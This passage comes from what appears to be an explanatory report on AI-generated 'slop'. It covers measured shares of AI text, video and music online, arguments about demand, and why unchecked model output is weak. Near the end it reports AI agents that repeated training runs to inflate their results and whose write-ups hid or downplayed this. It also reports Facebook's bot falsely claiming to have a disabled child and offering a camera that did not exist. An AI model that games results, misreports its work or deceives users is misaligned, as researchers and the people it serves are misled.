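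Researchers can correct for errors like these in a count of a million pages, but not in a verdict on a single text. In October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing announced its winner, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. The organizers put the story under review and had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

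Researchers can look for AI's influence without a detector. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, studied over 13 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They compared verified reviews, which are linked to a confirmed purchase or experience, with unverified ones, which are easier to fake, in the days around OpenAI's price cuts and model releases. After these events, unverified reviews became more negative than verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models had more effect than lower prices. Lerman and colleagues suspect that some firms use AI to attack competitors, though Trustpilot's filters may simply be better at removing fake praise. This method shows that AI changes what people post, but it can't measure how many reviews are generated.

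### Articles and web pages

About half of all new articles are AI-generated, according to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, took a random sample of 55,400 English-language articles, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It ran each article through three commercial detectors and averaged the results. The AI-generated share reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 48 percent within two years. It has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025 and was 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

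Graphite tested the detectors on articles from before ChatGPT, which were almost certainly human work, and found false positive rates of 1.4 to 1.8 percent. On 6,000 articles that Graphite generated itself, each detector missed 2 percent or less on average. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated share only slightly, to about 49.6 percent. But those 6,000 articles came straight from a model, and Graphite did not test the detectors on drafts that a person had edited. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that such mixed writing is now common.

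For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. It classified 14 percent of the articles as AI-generated, but only 7 percent of those in first place. The share was slightly higher among articles cited by ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, at 18 percent each. Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human-written articles and missed 0.6 percent of AI-generated ones. Correcting for these errors suggests that the true shares on Google may be lower, at about 10 percent overall and 3 percent in first place.

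Comparing AI's half of new articles with its 10 or 14 percent of search results makes Google look more selective than it is, because the results include articles from before ChatGPT, which can't be AI-generated. Graphite also compared pairs of articles that appeared for the same search term. The human ones ranked higher on average, but Graphite didn't match the pairs by age, and older pages have had more time to collect links.

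A page's age matters just as much in counts of the whole web. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. It flagged 10 percent of all the pages, but over a third of those published after ChatGPT came out.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of web pages in all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Among English pages the share was 33 percent, more than three times Pew's figure. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and 2026, and ran the detector Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on the English ones as well. They corrected for detector errors, partly by measuring how often the detectors flagged pages from before ChatGPT.

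False positives can't explain this difference, since Open Pangram flagged only about 1 percent of .com pages in Pew's samples from 2021. If Pew's pages resemble the English-only ones and both figures are right, Pew's method must miss about seven in ten of the pages that Visokay and colleagues count. Some of these probably had only light editing, since Pew looks for pages that AI wrote or substantially edited, while Visokay and colleagues include any text that a model has revised. If a shop owner asks a chatbot to correct the grammar on her page, the page could count in their study but not in Pew's, though few people would call it slop.

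Visokay and colleagues also find that growth is speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. Growth is compatible with Graphite's plateau, because if half of new articles are AI-generated every year, the share among all pages keeps rising as new pages join the old ones. But a steady half would not explain the acceleration. Graphite counts only articles and lists, while Visokay and colleagues also include the websites of hair salons, roofing contractors and dog walkers, whose owners may have taken up AI later.

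Most of the growth is on sites like these, which few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by PageRank, a score based on how many sites link to a domain and how important those sites are. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages in the lowest tier and 11.6 percent in the highest, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The score also represents the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on a domain. Over the whole period, the highest tier had about 4 percent of the pages but would take up 30 percent of that person's time, so they would see less AI text than the 24 percent suggests.

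He and Govindan come closer to counting slop, because they looked for websites that consist mostly of generated prose with little human input. Their system examines 15 pages per site, and in their tests it missed 1.5 percent of generated sites, compared with 15 percent when it examined only one page. It wrongly flagged only 0.12 percent of human sites. It also seems able to distinguish generation from editing, since it flagged at most three of 328 human-written sites after models had polished their text.

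Researchers classified 20.9 percent of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 as mostly generated, up from 2 percent in late 2022. To see what searchers find, they sent Bing 10,000 how-to questions in 2025. Of the sites in the results that they could classify, 13.6 percent were mostly generated, and about two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20. Both shares are lower bounds, since their detector misses text from the newest models. The count can't establish that nobody read the pages, but a fully generated site is more likely to be slop than an article with some AI phrasing.

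Established newspapers seem to contain less AI-generated text. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9 percent of the articles showed signs of AI, mostly in small local papers.

### Video

Nobody has a good count of how many videos on the major platforms are AI-generated. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how many AI videos people generate. They recorded every public video on OpenAI's Sora for 54 days, tracked a counter on the homepage of another service, HeyGen, for 90 days, and added figures published by six other companies. The total came to at least 6.2 billion videos a year, and perhaps as many as 9.5 billion. Elon Musk's Grok Imagine accounts for about 60 percent of the lower figure.

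These billions include advertisements, failed attempts and jokes that their makers never share. The total measures how much people generate, but it is weak evidence of how much anyone else has to watch.

The most cited source on what viewers see is Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*. Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in October 2025 and looked at the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, in its feed. It classified 104 of them (21 percent) as AI-generated and 165 (33 percent) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive and nonsensical videos. The two shares can't be added together because some videos are both. Brainrot also doesn't have to involve AI, so Kapwing's headline that 21 to 33 percent of the feed "may consist of AI slop or brainrot" doesn't give a range for slop alone.

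Kapwing also searched by hand through the 100 top trending channels in each country, a total of 15,000 according to the Daily Dot. It identified 278 of them, under 2 percent, as AI slop, but those channels had 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers. In this part of the study, Kapwing was specifically counting slop, which it defines as careless, low-quality content made to farm views or sway political opinion. The count depended on its staff's judgment of quality.

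Kapwing makes AI-powered video tools, as The Decoder notes. It gains publicity from a striking figure, and it may also have an interest in treating slop as separate from its own customers' videos. Its use of a single account is the more serious weakness. YouTube adjusts recommendations to what a person watches, so 500 videos in one feed are not 500 independent observations, and another new account might have been shown much more slop or much less.

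The New York Times found the same problem with children's videos. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026) reprints the investigation, which Fortune (2026) dates to February. Over several weeks, reporters watched popular children's channels such as CoComelon and then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos, using YouTube's labels, visible errors and a detector to identify those made with AI. One video showed a horse with two arms and four legs hatching from an egg.

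The widely repeated figure of over 40 percent comes from a single 15-minute session after a CoComelon video. It covers every video that appeared to contain AI visuals, and the reporters gave no average for all their sessions. Their investigation shows that a toddler's feed can quickly fill with AI videos, but not how often this happens.

### Music

Uploads and listening are easiest to compare in music, because Deezer publishes figures for both. Deezer uses its own detector to count songs that are entirely AI-generated. It received about 60,000 a day in January 2026, or 39 percent of all new music, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. By July, its chief executive was citing 90,000 a day in RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026).

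PCWPlus' Hungarian report *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* says that AI songs made up more than half of new music on Deezer on the busiest days in June. Some headlines, including Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*, left out that this was only on the busiest days. The claim is nearly right even without that detail. If the number of human songs stayed at January's level of about 94,000 a day, 90,000 AI songs a day would be 49 percent of the total.

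These songs get only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and Deezer says that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters upload songs and use fake plays to collect royalties. If 85 percent of the plays are fake, real people listening to AI songs account for only about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. Across the whole catalogue, 8 percent of streams are fraudulent, and AI songs account for at most about a third of those because they get so few plays overall.

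Deezer's figures don't measure how popular AI songs would be if they had the same exposure as other songs. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, on the company's site, that Deezer has kept more than 42 million of them out of its recommendations. People therefore have to find them through a search, a link or a playlist. A service that recommended AI songs like any others would presumably report more listening.

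The table puts the share produced beside the share that people come across. The dates differ, so the gaps are only approximate.

| Medium | Share produced | Share seen or heard | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles in English | 49.9%, early 2026 | 14% of articles in Google results, June 2025 | Mostly AI text, edited or not | Graphite |
| Websites in English | 20.9% of archived sites, January to July 2026 | 13.6% of sites in Bing's how-to results, 2025 | Sites generated almost throughout | He and Govindan |
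| YouTube Shorts | Unknown | 21% of one new feed, October 2025 | All AI-generated videos | Kapwing |
| Songs on Deezer | Over half on the busiest days, June 2026 | 1 to 3% of streams, mostly fraudulent | Fully AI-generated songs | PCWPlus |

How much AI content people see depends heavily on what platforms choose to show them. Deezer excludes AI songs from its recommendations and they get very few plays, while YouTube recommends AI videos and they get billions of views. People's tastes in music and video may also differ, but hardly by enough to explain the whole gap.

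### The argument from unmet demand

Many people watch AI videos, and Kommers and colleagues argue that slop exists partly because "people want more content than humans can supply". The unmet demand is for things that a particular person would gladly watch but nobody makes, because too few others would want them. It isn't a general shortage of films or songs. Economists call the best balance between variety and the cost of producing it optimum product diversity. When production gets cheaper, serving smaller audiences becomes worthwhile.

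Suppose 200 supporters of a village football club would each get 50 cents' worth of pleasure from a cartoon about their team, or $100 in total. Paying an animator $1,000 to make it wouldn't be worthwhile, but paying $1 to generate it with a model would be, even if the cartoon weren't very good. Kommers and colleagues similarly write that content need not be especially rewarding when it takes so little to make or find.

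This argument works best when the cartoon reaches only the supporters. Suppose a platform shows it to 10,000 people, and the 9,800 who have no interest in the club each spend five seconds on it before scrolling on. Together they lose over 13 hours, which at $10 an hour is worth $136, more than the cartoon was worth to the supporters. So cheap niche content can be good for the people who want it and still do more harm than good overall if it is shown to too many people who don't.

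The most successful slop is not very niche either. Bandar Apna Dost, the most-viewed AI channel in Kapwing's report, had 2.07 billion views for over 500 videos, mostly about a realistic monkey in human situations. Many were variations on the same set-up. The channel makes mass entertainment cheaply, but television has offered mass entertainment for decades. Deezer has started deleting AI songs that nobody has played for six months. A song for a tiny audience should get at least a few plays, so a song with none has not filled an unmet demand, though its maker loses almost nothing by uploading it.

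The billions of videos that people generate each year are better evidence for Kommers and colleagues' unmet-demand argument. Kling, one of the larger services, had over 12 million monthly users in early 2026, and presumably many of them wanted a particular video that did not exist. But videos seen only by the people who wanted them aren't slop, so the argument defends generative models better than it defends slop.

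### Enjoyment, and what views can show

Li and Banks counted 68 expressions of enjoyment among the Reddit users they studied, against 305 complaints about faults in the content. Some users found the videos cute or funny, and one said a video had taught them something. Others enjoyed the absurdity. Some wrote that they "ironically never skip" a video, and another user named a clip of people falling from a cliffside thrill ride as a favourite kind of slop because it was such an insane disaster.

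Li and Banks searched for the phrase "AI slop", which people rarely use for videos they like, so the ratio doesn't apply to the general public. The amount of enjoyment in the sample is notable because the search term is an insult. Some users reconciled the two by arguing that whatever they liked was not slop.

View counts avoid this bias, but they don't show why people watched. Li and Banks describe an AI-generated video with 186.5 million views, about a ginger cat who saves up for a ring and loses his partner to a rich white cat. Many of those viewers must have wanted to know how the story ended, but others may have watched for a few seconds because the video came up next. Some Reddit users said they had pressed "not interested" hundreds of times and kept getting slop, and others suspected that bots were inflating the likes.

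A view is even weaker evidence of demand when the viewer is two years old. One mother told The New York Times that her daughter had worked out how to scroll through Shorts on her account. She found several disturbing videos in the watch history and deleted the app. YouTube had counted those videos as watched, but the mother would not have chosen them. Syeda Jaria Hassan, who makes AI videos for children in Pakistan full-time, responded to criticism of such videos by saying that other children's channels and television also rely heavily on visual effects. That reasonably answers the charge that AI videos are uniquely distracting, but it doesn't show that parents want them.

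Subscriptions are a somewhat better measure, because a person has to choose to subscribe. The 278 slop channels had an average of about 800,000 subscribers each. Even if many of those subscribers are bots or follow several of the channels, some people very likely enjoy this material.

### The closure of Sora

OpenAI closed Sora's website and app in spring 2026, shortly after Coignion and colleagues finished recording its public feed. Sora had been one of the clearest tests of whether people want a feed of only AI videos, and critics could easily treat its closure as proof that they don't.

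The explanation seems more complicated. People posted 3.3 million public videos in those 54 days, or about 61,000 a day, so plenty of people were willing to make videos with Sora. But video is much more expensive to generate than text. If computing still cost roughly $1 million a day, the figure reported by Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, each public video cost OpenAI about $16. That overstates the cost of a single video, because the same money also paid for private videos and discarded attempts. Still, few of the public videos can have been worth close to $16 to a viewer or an advertiser.

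Coignion and colleagues see expense as a limit on generated video that text and images arguably never had. On this reading, Sora closed because there was some demand for its videos, but not enough to cover their cost. If computing gets cheap enough, a similar app could survive with no more demand than Sora had. The closure also did little to reduce supply, since Sora's public feed was adding about 22 million videos a year, while Grok Imagine alone was generating about 3.8 billion.

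### What changes when people know

People tend to object to AI content more when asked about it than when they come across it. Deezer and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Eighty percent agreed that all AI music should be labeled, and 60 percent of streaming users wanted fully AI-generated songs kept out of the main charts. Deezer markets itself partly on how it handles AI music, so these results serve its interests.

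In the same survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated songs in their playlists, while Deezer's own data show that 57 percent of people have at least one. The figures come from different groups, but if both applied to the same group, at least 31 percent would have AI songs and believe they had none. One song in a playlist of hundreds is enough to count, but the figures suggest that many people keep AI songs without noticing anything wrong with them. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, calls fully AI-generated music "nearly indistinguishable from human creation".

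Listeners can enjoy the sound of a song and object to how it was made without being hypocrites. In the survey, 69 percent said that fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods, and 67 percent feared that AI could make music less creative.

*PaperTok* (2026) gives similar results for videos about scientific research. Participants rated short AI-generated videos as more engaging and entertaining than two other kinds of video. When asked whether knowing that AI had made the videos affected their opinion, 36 percent of ordinary viewers and 66.7 percent of researchers said they trusted the videos less. Four of the ordinary viewers said they hadn't known that AI was involved.

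These percentages are self-reported, and people are not always good at judging what influenced them. A stronger experiment would show the same video to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one that AI had made it, so that any difference in ratings would be due to the label. To measure quality without the label, a researcher could ask people to choose between AI and human videos without saying which is which. Neither Deezer's survey nor *PaperTok*'s question separates the effects of label and quality as clearly, but in both cases people objected to the use of AI in work that they had accepted or even liked.

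## Why is output that nobody checks often weak?

Unchecked output is often weak because a short prompt leaves out most of what the reader needs, models tend to give typical answers, false sentences read as smoothly as true ones, and nobody throws away the bad drafts. The best models of late 2026 make far fewer obvious mistakes than those of a year earlier, but they still fail at real freelance projects more often than they succeed, and most slop comes from much cheaper processes.

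### What editors object to

For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib and colleagues first asked 19 experts in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology or philosophy to define slop and list its signs. Nine mentioned irrelevant material, seven mentioned factual errors and seven mentioned repetition. The researchers sorted the answers into three themes.

- *Information utility* covers whether a text sticks to its task and how much it says for its length.
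- *Information quality* covers factual errors and bias.
- *Style quality* covers repetition, stock structures, poor organisation, and language that is unnatural, wordy or needlessly complicated.

Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, said whether each text struck them as slop, and highlighted the faulty passages. The news articles included human originals, AI versions, and AI versions written with instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. All three editors marked as irrelevant a passage about Roman physicians treating gladiators, and all three marked a quotation misattributed to a climate scientist.

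The editors agreed fairly well on where the faults were but hardly at all on whether a whole text was slop. In news articles, 64 to 80 percent of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with the other's, depending on the pair. For the verdict on the whole text, pairs scored between −0.12 and 0.11 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is uncommon, but a measure that allows for this still gave only 0.07 to 0.21. One editor's verdict on one text therefore means little, although editors were more likely to call a text slop if they had marked more faults in it.

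Professional readers were more likely to call a news article slop if it was irrelevant, thin, poorly organised, biased or unsuitable in tone. For answers to search queries, they were more likely to do so if the answer had factual errors or poor structure. Factual errors did not significantly predict the verdict on news articles, probably because an editor can see padding on the page but has to look up a fact. Mistakes are also easier to notice in the search answers, which averaged only 55 words.

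Software was poor at identifying slop. The best statistical method, which used only features of sentence structure, scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shaib and colleagues also gave the editors' guide to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, which labelled 3 to 8 percent of texts as slop, compared with about 35 percent for the editors. The models' low agreement with the editors doesn't by itself show that they performed badly, since the editors barely agreed with each other. But each model missed at least 88 percent of the texts the editors called slop, so a producer who used one as a filter would have thrown away very little.

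### A short prompt leaves most of it open

Suppose someone asks a model for a 500-word review of the new café on Mill Street, but leaves out the cold coffee and the owner who used to run the bakery next door. The model can still write 500 words, probably about friendly staff and a cosy atmosphere, because café reviews usually mention them. However good the model is, the review will have little substance and may be false. AutoBait's prompts similarly supplied no medical facts.

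Giving a model source material helps, at least by making its output more varied. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, broke the answers into 70 million factual claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. Models given relevant passages from web pages made a wider range of claims than models relying on their training alone. Topics about the United States gained more than those about some other countries, because the available pages were more varied. The study did not measure whether the extra claims were useful, so it supports only part of the argument about context.

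A short prompt can also be enough to get good work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in a few sentences, for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. With no feedback from him along the way, it made a video with a twist ending that he considered to be at the level of a human expert. But almost any impressive video would have satisfied that request, whereas a café review has to match a particular café. Mollick also watched the video before he published it, and we can't infer from one success how often such a request fails.

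### Why the answers resemble each other

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. Developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on example answers and on judgments about which answers are better. This second stage, called post-training, makes the model more helpful but also narrows the range of what it writes.

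Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the narrowing with a quantity they call the branching factor:

Branching factor = e^(average entropy per token)

Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, and the branching factor expresses it as a number of equally likely choices. If four tokens are equally likely at every step, the branching factor is 4, and if one token is nearly certain, it is close to 1. The choices multiply, so ten steps allow about a million different texts with a factor of 4 (4^10), but about a thousand with a factor of 2. Yang and colleagues found that post-training typically cut the factor to between a half and a fifth of its earlier value. At the start of an answer it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2, so the opening was almost fixed. Their main tests used older models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

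The best-known result of this narrowing is a lighthouse keeper named Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four small current models simple requests such as "Write a story", 20,000 times in total. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 percent of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5 percent. At least one of 11 words, including lighthouse, Elias, Mara, Elara, keeper and clockmaker, appeared in 88.3 percent. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels.

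Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's public training data and found any of the 11 words in fewer than 4 percent of the stories used in post-training, so the models were not simply repeating what they had seen most often. The share rose from 3.0 percent in the first stage of post-training, which uses example answers, to 8.0 and 10.9 percent in the later stages, which reward preferred answers. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that this training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving lighthouse keepers as a safe choice, but they haven't tested this.

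404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026) reports that stories about Elias, now surnamed Thorne, are flooding self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites. Anyone who had read a dozen of these stories would probably have changed the name before publishing another, so the name's spread suggests that many publishers hadn't done that reading.

Simple requests exaggerate how alike generated stories are, but more specific requests don't remove the similarity. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) took 44 premises from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction and compared the users' stories with those of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. They tested which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a third, mostly using an automated method that agreed with human judges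 82 percent of the time. When the third story was by a person, another person's story was judged closer than a model's only 30.8 percent of the time. When it was by a model, a second story from the same model was usually judged closer 80 to 90 percent of the time.

A model's story can be closer to yours than another person's is. Suppose two human stories sit at 0 and 10 on a line and the model's sits at 5. The model's story is 5 away from each, while the human stories are 10 apart. Thennal and Hatzel think the largest models converge on an average story in roughly this way. It helped little to tell the models what to avoid or to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) adds that a higher temperature increases incoherence more than novelty.

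A typical story can still be a good one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had versions of OLMo 3 write 16 stories for each prompt. The base model's 16 amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, and those from two fully trained versions to about 2.6. But a separate model, acting as judge, preferred the trained versions' stories over 97 percent of the time. A trained version is therefore better for someone who reads one story, but may not be for someone who scrolls past hundreds. Similarly, *Echoes in AI* (2025) reports that any one of GPT-4's 100 continuations of a Kafka story might seem novel, but that reading many of them is deflating.

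Researchers disagree about whether models will always tend toward typical output. MINT Research describes this tendency as a structural feature that better training will not eliminate, but two results count against that. Karouzos and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 3 that had skipped the first two stages of post-training, and these kept nearly all of the base model's variety in fiction. However, their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, so they were no better in quality. Wright and colleagues found that the variety of factual claims in models' answers has increased substantially over three years. Every system they tested still had less variety than the first 40 Google results, and larger models had less than smaller ones. Developers can therefore change how varied a model's output is, but simply making the model larger does not seem to increase variety.

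### Fluent and false

A model can write "The museum opens at nine" as well as "The museum opens at ten", and whether it writes the true one depends on what was in its training data or what it can look up. Readers can't tell from the style which is true. MINT Research cites an experiment with 23,840 observations in which AI-generated deceptive explanations strengthened belief in false headlines and weakened belief in true ones. Being more inclined to reflect did not protect people from these effects.

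Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who consider it worse to state a wrong number confidently than to admit uncertainty, because "nobody downstream can tell the difference".

Small error rates also add up. Suppose an article makes 20 factual claims, each with an independent 98 percent chance of being right. The chance that the whole article is free of errors is 67 percent (0.98^20). A better model that gets each claim right 99.5 percent of the time raises this to 90 percent. But if people use the better model to write reports with 100 claims, only 61 percent of the reports will be free of errors. Longer work can therefore offset much of the gain in accuracy.

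### Nobody throws away the bad drafts

Writers and photographers produce plenty of bad work but never publish most of it. A slop producer publishes the first draft, so the public sees the model's average output instead of its best.

Suppose one draft in five is good. An unchecked draft is then good 20 percent of the time. If somebody generates ten drafts and can recognise a good one perfectly, the chance of having at least one to publish is:

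1 − 0.8^10 = 89 percent

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are good, and a check passes 90 percent of the good drafts and 10 percent of the bad ones. It passes 18 good drafts and 8 bad ones, so 69 percent of the drafts that pass are good. The table shows how this share depends on the quality of the drafts and the accuracy of the check.

| Good drafts before any check | Good share after a check that passes 10% of bad drafts | Good share after a check that passes 50% of bad drafts |
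|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 19% | 4% |
| 20% | 69% | 31% |
| 41.3% | 86% | 56% |
| 90% | 99% | 94% |

The 89 percent figure assumes that the drafts succeed or fail independently. Drafts from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so if the first is bad, the second probably has the same fault. If ten drafts are equivalent to only three independent ones, the chance of getting at least one good draft falls to 49 percent. Choosing among similar drafts therefore helps less, and a person who rewrites the prompt after a bad result may do better than one who just asks again.

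Selecting good drafts also costs more than reviewing a single draft. When 26 percent of drafts pass, somebody has to review nearly four for each one published, which costs about $38 at the $10 per review assumed earlier. A producer whose articles earn 50 cents each will not pay that, so the audience has to sort the good articles from the bad.

### How much has unsupervised work improved?

The 2.5 and 41.3 percent in the table are scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) on real paid freelance projects. The score is the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's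 *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 20.8 percent.

This is strong evidence that unsupervised work can improve. It also makes checking far more productive. If a client used the better check in the table, 86 percent of the projects they accepted would now be good, up from 19 percent in October 2025. A client who accepted everything would still get substandard work on nearly three in five projects.

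The agents' output also gets some checking. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as a model that tests and verifies its own work, so some of the improvement may come from automated checks before anyone sees the result. An agent that spends hours revising a project works very differently from a script that sends one prompt and publishes the reply.

Models can also take on longer tasks. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models, mostly on software tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. By definition, a model fails half the tasks at its horizon, so someone who hands over three days' work and uses the result unread has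 about an even chance of using failed work.

Results from ordinary office work are less impressive. The research group Epoch AI gave models 11 of its own tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, which is well short of finishing 65 percent of the tasks acceptably. They argue that many benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that these two models, released soon afterwards, also missed the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

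Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. This probably makes them harder to catch too. Anyone can see a hand with seven fingers, but a reader needs to know the subject to notice that a polished analysis has answered the wrong question.

### Proofs and open questions

In mathematics, a program can do the checking. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however persuasive the writing is. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (2026) published a Lean version of the proof alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. That month, Axiom Math (2026) announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents had written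 a computer-checked version of a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The work took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

A check as strict as a proof checker makes even a very low success rate useful. Suppose only one attempted proof in a thousand is right. If a check passed 10 percent of the bad attempts, under 1 percent of the proofs that passed would be good. A proof checker passes essentially none of the bad ones, so the proofs it accepts are correct, and the 999 failures use computing time but no reader's time. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant and decide whether it was worth proving.

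Research without such a check has gone worse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to try to invent a new way to train AI models. The target was to match the improvement from a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that improvement, and it apparently did so by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

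Both write-ups suggested success. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. If a worthless method has an even chance of beating the baseline in each run, it will beat it at least once in ten runs 99.9 percent of the time. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Selecting results with a bad check made the output look better without improving it, and the researchers had to examine every result themselves.

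In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Among other faults, the agents misjudged what counts as publishable, got stuck in dead ends, and drifted from their instructions.

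*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The research tests fit that description. The Remote Labor Index fits it less well, because freelance projects rarely have a single right answer, yet scores on them have risen sixteenfold in about a year. So open-ended work is improving too, but users have no equivalent of Lean for checking which results to trust.

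Average scores also don't show how predictable the failures are. A paper whose coauthors include Kapoor and Narayanan proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). For example, two systems might both be right 90 percent of the time, but one always fails on the same kind of request and the other fails at random. A reviewer can concentrate on that kind of request when checking the first system, but has to read everything from the second.

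### What a better model leaves unfixed

Better models can avoid fused bodies, misspelt signs, clumsy grammar and many mistakes about well-known facts without any extra work from users. The sameness of generated content depends more on the choices developers make in post-training, and it has been slower to improve.

Some output is weak because the model lacks context. A model has no way to find out that the coffee at a café on Mill Street was cold unless somebody goes there and writes it down. A model that can search the web may find a museum's opening hours, but not what a manager already knows or which of two projects she has privately decided to cancel. A stronger model given the same short prompt still lacks that context, so it will just write a more convincing guess.

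Context, such as knowledge of the right method, does not guarantee that a model will do a task well. Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had apparently memorised the human method, and these still did not fully solve the task.

Someone has to test a particular answer or look it up to know whether it is right. Even if a model's accuracy rises from 90 to 99 percent, the one wrong answer in a hundred still looks like the other 99. How much this matters depends on the use, since a 1 percent error rate is fine for film recommendations but alarming for drug doses.

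Agents can now do part of this work by searching for sources, running tests and revising, but this costs more than writing a first draft. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so an 800-word article of about 1,100 tokens costs roughly 4 cents. Using 500,000 output tokens to research and revise it would cost at least $20, and the article would need 4,000 views at $5 per 1,000 views to cover that. Even if prices fell tenfold, it would need 400 views, four times the average in the earlier example.

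## When is a chatbot that takes a person's place slop?

Hern and Milmo excluded chatbots from slop because chatbots are interactive. But in *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities*, Willison (2024) called Meta's bot in Facebook groups slop.

404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* reproduces a reply that Facebook's AI posted in a private group of tens of thousands of New York parents. A parent had asked about school programmes for children who are both gifted and disabled. The bot answered that it had such a child, praised the teachers at The Anderson School, and said it had heard mixed reviews of another programme. Facebook ranked this reply above every other comment. In a group near Boston for swapping unwanted items, the bot offered someone a "gently used" Canon camera that did not exist, according to The Conversation's *AI chatbots are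 intruding into online communities*.

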